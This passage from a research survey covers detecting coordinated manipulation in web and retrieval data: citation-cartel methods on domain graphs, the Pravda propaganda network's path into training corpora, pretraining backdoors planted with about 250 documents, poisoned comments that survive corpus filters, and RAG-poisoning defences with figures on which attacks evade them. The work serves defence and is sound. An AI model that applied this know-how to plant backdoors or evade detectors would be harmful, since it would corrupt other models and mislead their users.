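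A proper test would need sites known to share an operator, plus honest sites on the same subjects that also link to each other. The Webseed group is closer to this than any sites on a list of unreliable news sources, since the evidence that its sites belong together is their shared ownership.

### CIDRE's test on a web graph

With few changes, CIDRE's calculation could run on a graph of domains. The weight Wᵢⱼ would be the number of pages on domain i that link to domain j, ignoring links in menus and footers. The block model would group domains that link in similar ways, which should roughly separate subjects and languages. The formula for the expected number would stay the same, with links in place of citations.

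Suppose a block of gardening sites makes 200,000 links and receives 200,000, of which 120,000 stay inside the block. Site A makes 300 links and site B receives 150. The expected number of links from A to B is 120,000 × (300 ÷ 200,000) × (150 ÷ 200,000) = 0.135. If A links to B from 60 pages, the excess is clear. A's donor score is 60 ÷ 300 = 0.20 and B's recipient score is 60 ÷ 150 = 0.40. Both scores exceed 0.15 and the pair's link total exceeds 50, so CIDRE would report the pair. But the links might have an innocent explanation, such as A being a gardener's advice blog and B the same gardener's seed shop.

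Such cases would be very common because the web is sparse. CIDRE raises any expected number below 1 to 1, and in this block the formula gives more than 1 only for fairly large sites, such as two with about 580 links each. For nearly all other pairs, the null model makes no difference to the test. If 1% of all edges passed, seven links would be enough for any of these pairs to pass. The null model would then do little more than a fixed cutoff, a much more serious problem for the web than for journals.

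The other settings don't transfer neatly either. The web has no equivalent of the two-year citation window. An investigator could instead require most of the links to have appeared within a few months, but a new site or a news event can also attract many links in a short time. There is also no list of suspended websites to justify the 0.15 threshold.

Even so, the scores would pick up some real schemes. A single site supplied 6.6 million of the links to Global Research, or 30% of the total, which is twice the threshold. The 102 Webseed sites might be harder to find with CIDRE, even though they are densely linked. If the block model put them in a block of their own, it would treat their heavy linking as normal.

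It may be better to test whether two sites share more linkers than expected by chance, which combines a null model with the idea behind Williams and Carley's overlap. If 200 of the 5,000 sites in a block link to u and 300 link to v, about 200 × 300 ÷ 5,000 = 12 sites would link to both by chance. If 90 did, the pair would be worth investigating, even if u and v had no links to each other. One site with a million links wouldn't skew this test. But the test would still flag two popular guides that many gardeners recommend, so the expected number would also have to account for popularity within narrower subjects.

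No published study appears to have run a citation cartel detector on a pretraining corpus. Kojaku and colleagues suggest other uses for CIDRE, such as looking for predatory publishing in a graph of authors and journals, but web text isn't among them. They also warn that inspecting groups by hand becomes difficult in larger networks, and a graph of web domains is far larger than any graph of journals. A much smaller first trial could use Common Crawl's domain graph from early 2021, when Sehgal and colleagues mapped the Webseed sites. It could measure how many of the 102 sites the detector recovers and how many honest groups it also reports.

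## Would graph methods notice poison in pretraining data?

Whether graph methods would notice poison depends on where it is. A network of sites run by one operator, such as the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, leaves several kinds of connection that a graph method could use, although investigators found Pravda without using such a method. Comments scattered across other people's pages leave almost no trace in a graph of domains, and a modest number of them might be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

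### What is the Pravda network?

VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), a technical report from the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, describes 193 sites in three sets.

| Set | Created | Sites | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news portals | 2013–2023 | 147 | People in Russia and Ukraine |
| Sites with names ending in "-news.ru" | 2022 | 41 | Russian speakers in Ukraine |
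| Sites with "pravda" in their names | 2023 | 5 | People in western countries that support Ukraine |

These sites copy all their articles from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and the websites of local institutions, and the operator has automated the copying. In less than three months of 2023, the five western sites published 152,464 articles, or about 340 per site per day. Much of the text is machine translated, with errors such as a French article that called Catherine Colonna, then the foreign minister, "The Column".

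Few people read the sites. The five western sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. According to *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, the network almost certainly exists to shape the answers of language models. That may be its purpose now, but the oldest sites date from 2013, before influencing chatbots was a plausible goal.

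The network has kept growing. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) puts its 2024 output at 3.6 million articles. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) puts its 2025 output at 6.3 million, from nearly 300 active sites. Both reports are by staff at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation.

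Other websites, including Wikipedia, link to the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, published in March 2025 with the Finnish company CheckFirst, counted 1,907 links on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The Russian and Ukrainian editions had 79% of the links, and the English edition had 133.

Many of these links are probably innocent. Wikipedia's most-cited site was crimea-news.com, one of the older local portals, and VIGINUM describes much of those portals' content as fairly apolitical news about sport, festivals and local institutions. An editor could easily cite one without knowing who runs it. At least one case looks more deliberate. In December 2023, a user added two Pravda articles as sources to a French Wikipedia article about a naval operation in the Red Sea, the day after the Wikipedia article was created.

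Links like these matter for training data because developers value Wikipedia highly. If a Wikipedia article repeats a claim from Pravda, blocking Pravda's own sites won't remove the claim from the corpus.

### How much of Pravda reaches training data?

In its 2026 audit, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's English-language site. It found 37 articles as of November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

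That is rapid growth from almost nothing, but 40,000 pages is still few. A monthly release of Common Crawl has roughly two billion pages, so even if one release held all 40,000, they would be one page in 50,000. A developer may also filter out many of the 40,000 because they are poor quality or duplicate agency stories already in the corpus.

The effect could be larger on narrow subjects, where the corpus has little other text, and in languages with less text overall. DFRLab expects the pages to skew future models on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy. This is plausible, but DFRLab could not test it. DFRLab needed a large model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. That model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

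DFRLab therefore tested older material from other operations. It gave the model an article's opening sentence and checked whether the model could continue the article word for word. One source was Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the long-running Russian influence operation Doppelgänger. Another was Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media through sites made to look like independent news outlets.

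| Material | What Common Crawl held | Could Llama reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A 2023 article on alleged US biolabs in Ukraine, from the Russian state outlet RT | At least 17 copies | Yes, almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Glassbridge news pages | Pages without article text | No |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Yes, in the examples reported |

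The Glassbridge news pages were empty because a script loads the article after the page opens, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. The press releases on the same sites don't depend on a script, so they were archived in full. Whether propaganda gets into the archive can therefore depend on how a site happens to load its text.

DFRLab concludes that training data are already compromised, but the evidence is a bit thin. RT is openly a state outlet, so its presence in a corpus isn't hidden coordination. Companies also send press releases to many websites at once, so Llama may have learned these from a copy on another site.

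The Doppelgänger result is ambiguous too. DFRLab takes it as a sign that archived pages aren't always used to train a model. But a model can be trained on a page without being able to reproduce it, especially if the page appears only once or twice, so Llama may have been trained on the Doppelgänger pages.

### Does Pravda change what chatbots say?

Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network spread and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of the answers repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive.

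In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two locations, four times each, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and nearly all of those came from Microsoft's Copilot. Just four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

They also criticise NewsGuard's test, saying that its prompts were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, that NewsGuard did not publish them all, and that it counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. The last criticism seems inconsistent with The Decoder's breakdown, which has a separate category for debunked claims. The choice of prompts is probably the main reason the two results differ. All 34 citations came from prompts about very specific claims, and none came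 from the three prompts about widely debunked claims.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the chatbots' citations of the Pravda network to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover. They argue that if the network had successfully "groomed" the models, its sites should appear in answers to all kinds of prompts. Instead, the chatbots cited Pravda when they could find little else.

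That test seems too demanding, because an operator can succeed by filling the gaps. VIGINUM found that the French Pravda site didn't appear among Google's first results for a general search such as "France Ukraine", but came top for "leader palestine syndicate". A network that publishes hundreds of articles a day will often be the only source on an obscure point. Lawfare describes how a false story can saturate fringe outlets until chatbots pick it up, and Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, describes the data void findings as compatible with NewsGuard's. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void deliberately. The two sides disagree more about how often ordinary users will see the false claims, and how much credit the operator deserves, than about how the claims get into answers.

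Neither side has much data. Alyukov and colleagues collected all their answers on one day in April 2025, and 416 answers to 13 prompts provide much less evidence than answers to 416 different prompts. In NewsGuard's 2026 test, Marchl and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in only three of 20 answers (15%) to typical users. An informal retest from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) covered two of NewsGuard's claims, and ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both.

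More importantly for pretraining, these tests mostly measured retrieval. Alyukov and colleagues chose chatbots connected to search engines, and Claude had been able to search the web for a year when Marchl and colleagues tested it. If an answer cites a Pravda page, the search found that page, but the model may have learned nothing from Pravda during training. The company running the chatbot could prevent such citations by blocking the domain.

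### Which edges would have exposed Pravda?

VIGINUM's investigation began with one site, pravda-fr.com. Its analysts noticed four other sites with the same server address, page structure, layout and external links. The design also resembled sites aimed at Ukraine that they had already seen. Those sites had the same favicon, the small icon in a browser tab, and their servers were in the same narrow range of addresses. A distinctive word in the page code helped the analysts identify 41 of these Ukraine-focused sites. They then found the other 147 through server addresses.

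This is effectively a graph search. The analysts started at a known node and followed edges to new ones. The edges were shared hosting and shared code, which could stand in for citations on the web. The analysts had no null model, but requiring several unusual matches gave them much the same protection. All the "pravda" and "-news.ru" sites used the network of one Russian hosting company, which alone would mean little because a hosting company has many customers. It is much harder to explain as a coincidence that they also shared a favicon, a template and a narrow range of addresses.

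Hyperlink analysis might have worked too. *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (Williams, 2025) describes a study that ran community detection and several link measures on nearly 100 Pravda sites. The study found clusters of sites that link heavily to one another, as in a link farm, and groups that receive links from many small, low-quality sites. These patterns matched what journalists had already reported.

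However, investigators had already identified those sites, so the study shows that Pravda has an unusual link structure, but not that a search of the whole web would have found it. A fair test would mix the Pravda sites with millions of other domains and count how many honest groups scored as high. Local newspapers with the same owner would be an obvious source of false positives, since they also share a template and link to each other.

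Incoming links are even harder to interpret because both critics of the Pravda network and people who believe it link to its sites. Marc Faddoul of the nonprofit AI Forensics told NewsGuard that articles exposing the sites could be pushing them up in search results. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found that most of the English-language pages it reviewed did not identify the linked Pravda articles as part of a Russian operation. A detector that treated every site linking to Pravda as part of the operation would flag Wikipedia, news outlets and fact-checkers.

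Copied text is a more obvious clue, because the sites contain little else. Within one language, a search for duplicates would connect Pravda to the agencies it copies, but also to every honest site that runs the same agency stories. It would miss the connections among the five western sites, which publish in different languages.

Joining sites that use the same obscure sources may work better. Bibliometricians similarly join papers that cite the same references, which they call bibliographic coupling. Pravda articles name their sources at the bottom, so VIGINUM was able to list the 20 French-language Telegram channels that pravda-fr.com used most. Another of the site's sources had only 474 subscribers. Relying on several of the same tiny Telegram channels might make two sites suspicious, but carrying stories from TASS, the Russian state news agency, wouldn't. This would work best for sites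 aimed at the same audience, because the Pravda network chooses different channels for different places.

It also matters whether the graph's nodes are domains or hosts. By early 2025 the network was using 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries, according to CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network*. In a graph of domains, france.news-pravda.com and finland.news-pravda.com are the same node, so the links between them disappear. A graph of hosts would keep them separate. But putting the network on one domain makes it easier to block.

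For a network like this, a graph method would be most useful for extending the blocklists that corpus developers already use. A search outwards from known sites could add new ones as the operator creates them. Links could also help with the Wikipedia problem by showing which pages cite a blocked site, so that editors can check them. Both uses start from known sites, so the method wouldn't have to find the network from scratch, which is harder.

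### Poison without a network

A backdoor could take far less text than Pravda produces. Souly and colleagues installed one with 250 documents, regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They considered a rise of 50 after the trigger phrase a clear success. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size.

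Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a less drastic backdoor. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen rather than their share of the data. The same was true for fine-tuning, the later training on chosen examples, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

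These are simple behaviours. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that commercial models go through. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any poisoned documents into the training data, rather than the number needed.

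Graf and colleagues tried to measure that difficulty for comments on other people's web pages. The table splits their three-stage estimate further by listing each filter separately. The right-hand column applies the rates to about 190,000 random pages, the number needed to yield 250 poisoned ones.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,600 |
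| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| The page is in English | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

The overall rate is about 0.13%, and Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. This comparison is less alarming than it sounds because, on these figures, an attacker would have to target about half the pages in Common Crawl to match Wikipedia's share.

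The estimate of 190,000 pages is probably too low for a backdoor like the one in Souly and colleagues' study. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. Matching the amount of text in 250 of those documents would take more than 8,000 comments. Nobody seems to have tested whether 250 short comments would be enough. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need several million pages, which would be much easier to notice.

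The estimate is also limited because it relies on one public set of filters, and the companies that build the largest models may crawl and filter differently. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues counted comments in saved pages and did not post any on live sites. Some of those sites may block automated comments, which would lower the true rate.

### What do existing filters remove?

The filters removed about 95% of the pages that reached them, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison. For example, a Portuguese recipe page fails the language filter whether or not someone has tampered with it. The filters evaluate whole documents, and a planted comment of 37.5 words would be less than 4% of a 1,000-word page, so the result depends almost entirely on what the page's owner wrote.

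Judging whole documents would explain why planted comments survived about as often as natural ones and why removing duplicates made no difference. Graf and colleagues also reworded the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which had survived, but this did not significantly improve the survival rate.

Advertisements are an exception. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Scripts load advertisements after the page opens, so the crawler misses them, as it missed the Glassbridge articles.

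Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages containing four kinds of poison.

| Kind of poison | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A trigger for unsafe answers | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

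Rewriting would destroy most backdoors that depend on an exact string of characters, including one like Souly and colleagues'. It is much less useful against planted opinions, since a good paraphrase is supposed to preserve them. Rewriting could also make planted comments harder for a graph detector to find, because it removes the shared wording that might have connected them.

### Does the influence survive later training?

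Graf and colleagues tested opinions about rival companies in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smallest and largest models preferred the favoured company, before and after training on clean instructions.

| Model and stage | No poison | Poison is 0.001% of tokens | Poison is 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million, before instructions | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
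| 65 million, after | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion, before instructions | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion, after | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

At the higher dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest about 14%. When the planted text had no question-and-answer labels, and so looked most like an ordinary comment, the largest model kept none of the effect. This is somewhat reassuring, but the largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

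*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that some backdoors survived later training on clean data and became more effective as models grew, up to four billion parameters, the largest size tested. Later training is therefore not a safe substitute for keeping poison out of the pretraining data. One possible explanation is that instruction training includes many questions that call for a balanced opinion but hardly ever includes the backdoor's trigger, so nothing corrects the hidden behaviour.

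### Why a domain graph would miss scattered comments

Planting 250 comments on 250 different websites already in the graph would add no nodes, and if the comments contained no links, it would add no edges either. CIDRE would compare the same observed and expected numbers as before and reach the same result. TrustRank would give each page whatever trust its host had earned through its existing links. A better null model wouldn't help, because the comments would create no excess links to detect.

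Information about site owners doesn't help either. Hosting, tracking codes, templates and registration dates helped expose Pravda because one operator had set up all the sites. Here, the same details describe 250 innocent owners with no connection to each other.

The comments can poison training data without containing links. Links would make them easier to catch, because thousands of unrelated sites would begin linking to the same target, a pattern search engines have been fighting for years.

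The comments do share a message, and they may have appeared around the same time. To use either similarity, a detector has to treat each comment as a separate node. It could then join comments with similar text, although varied wording would weaken those edges. Current pipelines make it difficult to separate the comments because text extraction usually merges them with the article.

Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the rest of the page, so that developers can drop them or filter them more strictly. They also suggest comparing saved copies of the same page from different crawls to find new text. That would give each comment an approximate date that doesn't depend on the date shown on the page. A detector could then look for groups of similar comments that appeared on unrelated sites between the same two crawls. Graf and colleagues propose the comparison as a way to flag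 risky pages, but they did not test it or a graph built from it.

Such a detector should run on the raw crawl, before the filters. In the example of 190,000 attempts, about 6,500 pages would carry a planted comment, but only 250 would reach the finished corpus. The filters would therefore remove 96% of the evidence while leaving enough poison for a possible backdoor. The loss is worse for a graph because it depends on pairs of comments, which would fall from about 21 million to about 31,000.

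Defenders also have an advantage because they act second. Anthropic points out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data, and the developer can adapt the inspection to known attacks. But 6,500 pages would be only about one in 300,000 in a crawl of two billion, and many honest comments also resemble each other, such as those from strangers thanking a blogger for a great post.

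## Do similarity graphs find planted documents in retrieval corpora?

Similarity graphs usually find planted documents in laboratory tests, as long as the attacker plants several documents for the same question and doesn't try to hide from the detector. Their main drawback is that they also remove honest documents that agree with each other. Unlike a graph of domains, a similarity graph can connect planted documents on unrelated sites that never link to each other.

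### Why retrieval helps the defender

If an attacker plants five documents for one question, all five have to match that question and support the same answer, so they tend to resemble one another.

A detector measures the resemblance with an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in 900 cases, covering three attacks on three collections of questions. In 896 of them, the planted documents were closer to one another on average than to the honest documents in the same search results. A clustering algorithm put all the planted documents in a single cluster in 862 cases.

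Retrieval also concentrates the planted documents. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, a paper for next year's Web Conference, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) wrote three false passages for each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set. Their system gave the model five passages per question. These included at least one planted passage in 94.1% of cases and all three in 52.9%. These figures overstate the attack's success, because Li and colleagues added the planted passages directly to the shortlist from the first stage of the search. When the planted passages had to get through that stage too, the figures fell to 76.6% and 19.9%.

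Even so, planted text that is a negligible part of the corpus can make up most of what the model reads about a targeted question. That makes it much easier to find than one comment in 300,000 pages. But the defender doesn't know which questions are targeted, so a detector that checks every question will mostly check harmless ones.

### Scanning the whole database

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, look for planted documents before anyone asks a question. Their detector has three steps:

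1. It computes an embedding for every document and joins each document to the ten most similar ones. An edge exists if either document is in the other's top ten.
2. It takes a random half of the edges, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities, and deletes every edge in the graph that doesn't exceed the threshold τ = μ + 2.5σ.
3. It looks for cliques, which are groups of at least three documents that all have edges to each other, and removes every document in them.

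Suppose the mean similarity is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.08, so the threshold is 0.90. Five planted documents with similarities of 0.93 would keep all ten edges between them and form a clique. Two honest articles about the same bridge might also have a similarity of 0.93, but CleanBase would keep them because there are only two. If a third article were just as similar to both, CleanBase would remove all three.

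Without the second step, CleanBase flagged 99.5% of the honest documents in the Natural Questions database, because nearly every document has neighbours that are also neighbours of each other. Community detection has the same problem with journals, where it mostly finds academic fields.

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase against nine attacks on six databases of 5,183 to 5.4 million documents. The average false positive rate was 1.9% for eight attacks and 1.6% for the other. The share of planted documents it missed varied much more. In the table, attack success is the share of targeted questions on which the system gave the attacker's answer. PoisonedRAG plants false answers to a particular question, GASLITEing tries to cover several questions with each document, and Phantom's documents take effect only when a question contains a trigger.

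| Attack | Planted documents missed | Attack success without CleanBase | Attack success with CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks that plant explicit instructions | 0–2.0% | 75.2–84.8% | 5.2–8.2% |
| GASLITEing | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| PoisonedRAG, attacker can't access the search model | 5.7% | 52.7% | 8.3% |
| Phantom | 16.5% | 40.2% | 11.5% |
| PoisonedRAG, attacker has full access to it | 34.2% | 58.3% | 29.5% |

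CleanBase cut the average success rate across all nine attacks from about 70% to 9%. Much of that 9% may be mistakes the model would make without any planted documents. CleanBase removed every document planted by the simplest attack, yet the model still gave the attacker's answer 6.3% of the time.

CleanBase is weak against the attack in the last row of the table, in which a program adjusts each planted document to match the question without regard to the others. On Natural Questions, it missed 72.6% of these documents. So documents that match the same question tend to match each other, but not always, and how closely they match depends on how the attacker wrote them.

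Comparing documents still worked better than checking them one at a time. PromptGuard and DataSentinel both check single documents for injected instructions. PromptGuard flagged 27.9% of honest documents. DataSentinel flagged only 0.4% of them, but it missed more than 97% of PoisonedRAG's documents, which can mislead a model without containing an instruction.

CleanBase's results also depend heavily on the embedding model. On Natural Questions, against the version of PoisonedRAG without access to the search model, it missed 9.6% of planted documents with its default embedding model and 92.6% with ANCE, another common one. Jin and colleagues could compare the two because they knew which documents they had planted, but a defender with a real database would have to choose an embedding model without that information.

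Removing honest documents did little harm in the main test, because other documents often contained the same information. Answer accuracy on questions that no attacker had targeted was 74.7% before cleaning and 75.1% after. But 1.9% of a database with millions of documents is a lot of text, and some of it may contain information found nowhere else in the database.

### Why agreement among sources can mislead

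Another defence is to accept whatever most of the retrieved documents support. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) does this with a graph. The language model answers the question from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Each document is a node, and an edge joins two documents whose answers contradict each other. The system then keeps the largest set of documents with no edges between them, breaking ties in favour of the set with higher-ranked search results.

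This method works well when planted documents are a minority. Shen and colleagues prove that it will very probably keep no planted documents if there are enough documents, the attacker controls at most a fifth of them, and the contradiction checker is accurate enough. With a perfect checker, it works as long as the attacker controls less than half.

Relying on the largest consistent set of retrieved passages can't work in a case that Jiao and colleagues describe, where the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five of the ten passages were planted and named Montgomery County. Four honest passages named the correct county, Lehigh, and the tenth was irrelevant. The largest consistent set would therefore contain the five planted passages and none of the four correct ones.

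Li and colleagues measured how this failure develops as more planted passages reach the model. They also tested RobustRAG, an earlier defence based on majority voting, which gave identical results because all the answers were short.

| Planted passages among the five | Attack success, no defence | ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG | CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 22.8% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 6.7% |
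| 3 | 57.8% | 59.1% | 8.1% |

(CoordGuard is Li and colleagues' own defence. Its column and the "no defence" column come from a controlled test that varied only the number of planted passages. The column for the other two comes from grouping questions by how many planted passages the search happened to pick, so harder questions may account for part of the rise.)

Two planted passages out of five were enough to make the consensus defences nearly useless. Some honest passages contain no useful answer and others contain different answers, so two planted passages that agree can be the largest group without being a majority.

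Jiao and colleagues found a similar decline with OpenAI's GPT-4o on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one article. When planted documents increased from three to five out of ten, the attack's success rate against ReliabilityRAG rose from 16% to 46%. With five planted documents and no defence, the rate was only 30%, so ReliabilityRAG made the attack more successful. It still helped a weaker model, Llama-2-13B, reducing the attack's success rate from 77% to 48%.

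These attacks break the assumptions of Shen and colleagues' proof, so they don't refute it. The researchers argue that planting many highly ranked documents is hard because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. That is reasonable for popular questions, but less so for the obscure subjects on which the Pravda network can be the main source. They also suggest PageRank or citation counts as possible measures of a document's reliability, but link farms and citation cartels exist to inflate those numbers.

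### Treating agreement as a warning

CoordGuard reverses the logic. It looks only at the passages that the search has picked for a question, and removes the group that is most tightly connected and most relevant. For each pair of passages i and j, it calculates

> affinity of i and j = similarity of i and j × min(relevance of i, relevance of j)

where relevance is the passage's similarity to the question. If two passages have a similarity of 0.90 and relevances of 0.85 and 0.80, their affinity is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. If the second passage had a relevance of only 0.30, the affinity would be 0.27. Using the lower relevance prevents CoordGuard from targeting a tight group of passages about some other subject.

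Next, it compares each affinity with those of the other pairs in the same search result. It subtracts their median and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. It joins two passages if the result is above 1. Any connected group of two or more passages is a candidate, with the score

> score = average similarity × average relevance × log(1 + number of passages)

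CoordGuard can remove the highest-scoring group every time, or only when its score is unusually high compared with scores from harmless questions. The table shows the trade-off on Natural Questions. Attack success is measured only on questions where the search returned at least one planted passage, and "clean" means without planted passages.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean questions |
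|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| ReliabilityRAG or RobustRAG | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| CoordGuard, always removes a group (e5 embedding) | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| CoordGuard, always removes a group (Contriever embedding) | 21.1% | 25.4% |
| CoordGuard, removes only high-scoring groups (Contriever embedding) | 33.1% | 31.5% |

CoordGuard's strictest setting removes most of the benefit of retrieval. The model got 19.2% of the clean questions right under this setting, compared with 15.5% when it had no documents. The gentler setting, which acts only on scores above the 80th percentile for harmless questions, is more practical. It lowers accuracy by about one percentage point but still lets a third of the attacks succeed.

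The always-remove setting does so much harm because its grouping rule nearly always finds something to remove. By definition, about half of the pairs have affinities at least one median absolute deviation from the median. If the affinities are spread evenly on both sides, roughly a quarter of the pairs will be far enough above the median to count as connected, even when none of the five passages is planted. In the tests, CoordGuard removed a group for 92% of attacked questions and 90% of clean ones, and the average group contained about half of the passages.

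CoordGuard does, however, choose the right half surprisingly well. On the questions where a group formed, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time with CoordGuard, compared with 46.9% when Li and colleagues removed the same number of passages at random. CoordGuard is much better at picking out the planted passages in an attack than at telling whether there is an attack. Across seven embeddings, the AUC for separating attacked questions from clean ones was only 0.66 to 0.74, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

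Removing the poison also usually doesn't restore the right answer. Among questions where the undefended system gave the attacker's answer, the strictest setting produced the correct answer 21% of the time and the attacker's answer 12% of the time. In most of the other cases, the model gave a third answer. Replacing the removed passages with lower-ranked ones raised the correct share to 40%, but Li and colleagues had set up the test so that the replacements contained no poison.

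The loss of accuracy also varies between collections. On HotpotQA, always removing a group reduced attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. In Natural Questions, the honest evidence for a question often forms a single tight group. These questions made up 80% of the clean questions on which CoordGuard reduced accuracy.

### When the planted document is the odd one out

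Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, start from the opposite assumption, that a planted document resembles the question but not the honest documents around it. GRADA retrieves ten documents and builds a similarity graph with edge weights

> weight of i and j = max(similarity of i and j − 0.4 × (relevance of i + relevance of j), 0)

GRADA then runs a version of PageRank on this graph, so that a document scores highly if other high-scoring documents resemble it, and passes the top five to the model. While CoordGuard multiplies by relevance to find planted documents that agree, GRADA subtracts relevance so that a planted document gains little from echoing the question.

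GRADA works well against one planted document. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, it cut PoisonedRAG's attack success rate from 55.7% to 3.0% and raised accuracy on the attacked questions from 33.3% to 58.0%. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate fell from 59% to 10%, but accuracy on clean questions also fell, from 64.3% to 50.0%. A HotpotQA question may need documents on different subjects, so a legitimate document can look like an outlier.

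Zheng and colleagues planted only one document because the usual five filled every place in the search results and the attack always succeeded. They pointed out that the five documents formed an obvious cluster, which a separate step could merge into one document. This assumes that the problem CleanBase is meant to solve has already been solved. They also reported that GRADA becomes less effective as the number of planted documents rises.

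Li and colleagues tested both methods on 977 questions with up to three planted passages in the search results. Attack success was 15.3% with CoordGuard and between 24.5% and 35.2% with GRADA, depending on the setting. The comparison may be a bit unfair to GRADA, because their version appears to reward relevance instead of subtracting it. Zheng and colleagues got their best results by subtracting it. SeCon-RAG did worse, at 40.7%. It splits the passages into two clusters and keeps the more consistent one, which under this attack is often the planted one.

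GRADA and CoordGuard would be hard to combine, because GRADA promotes a dense group of documents and CoordGuard deletes it. Which approach is right depends on how many documents the attacker has planted, which the defender doesn't know. Link farms caused a similar problem for PageRank.

### What CIDRE has that these methods lack

None of the papers on CleanBase, CoordGuard, GuardRAG and GRADA cites research on citation cartels. Jin and colleagues compare their task to finding fake accounts on social networks, while Zheng and colleagues draw on PageRank and research on web spam. Their fields therefore probably developed the idea of looking for suspicious density without borrowing it from bibliometrics.

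CleanBase is the method most similar to CIDRE. Both build a graph of a whole collection, discard the edges that aren't unusually strong, and report the groups that remain. But CIDRE's null model accounts for field and size, while CleanBase compares the similarity of every pair of documents with the same average, regardless of topic.

Legitimate documents on some topics closely resemble one another. If similarities followed a normal distribution, about 0.6% of edges would exceed CleanBase's threshold. If those edges were also scattered at random, fewer than one document in 10,000 would end up in a clique. But CleanBase flagged 1.8% of the legitimate documents in Natural Questions. Strong similarities between legitimate documents must therefore be concentrated in parts of the database, probably around subjects that many documents describe in similar words.

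GuardRAG takes ten documents, removes near-exact copies, and clusters the rest. It then removes the cluster of at least three documents that scores highest for relevance, size and compactness. To decide how close two documents must be to share a cluster, it measures the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and places a threshold in the middle of the largest gap. For the Macungie question, nine of the distances were between 0.31 and 0.57, and the tenth was 0.82. The threshold was therefore about 0.70, which put all nine passages that named a county in one cluster.

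GuardRAG removed them all and left the model with a page of apartment listings. The closest pair in the set was two genuine passages that both described Macungie as the second oldest borough in Lehigh County. The model still answered correctly, presumably from what it had learned in training.

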